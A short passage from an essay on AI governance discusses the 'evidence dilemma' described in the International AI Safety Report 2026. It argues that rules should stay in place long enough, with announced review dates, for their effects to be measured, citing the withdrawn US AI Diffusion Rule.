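Even with these remedies, evidence arrives more slowly than the technology changes. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the resulting problem an evidence dilemma. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The United Nations panel, which Bengio co-chairs, uses the same term and stresses the danger of waiting, since the evidence may arrive too late to act on.

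One reasonable response is to base long-term commitments, such as training inspectors or building institutions, on findings that last, and to make measures that depend on lags or prices easy to revise. But revising rules too freely can prevent anyone from learning whether they work. The United States withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule before most companies had to comply, so nobody learned whether it would have kept chips or model weights from the people it was meant to exclude. A government that wants to learn from a rule has to leave it in place long enough to measure its effects, and should announce the review date and the indicators when it issues the rule.
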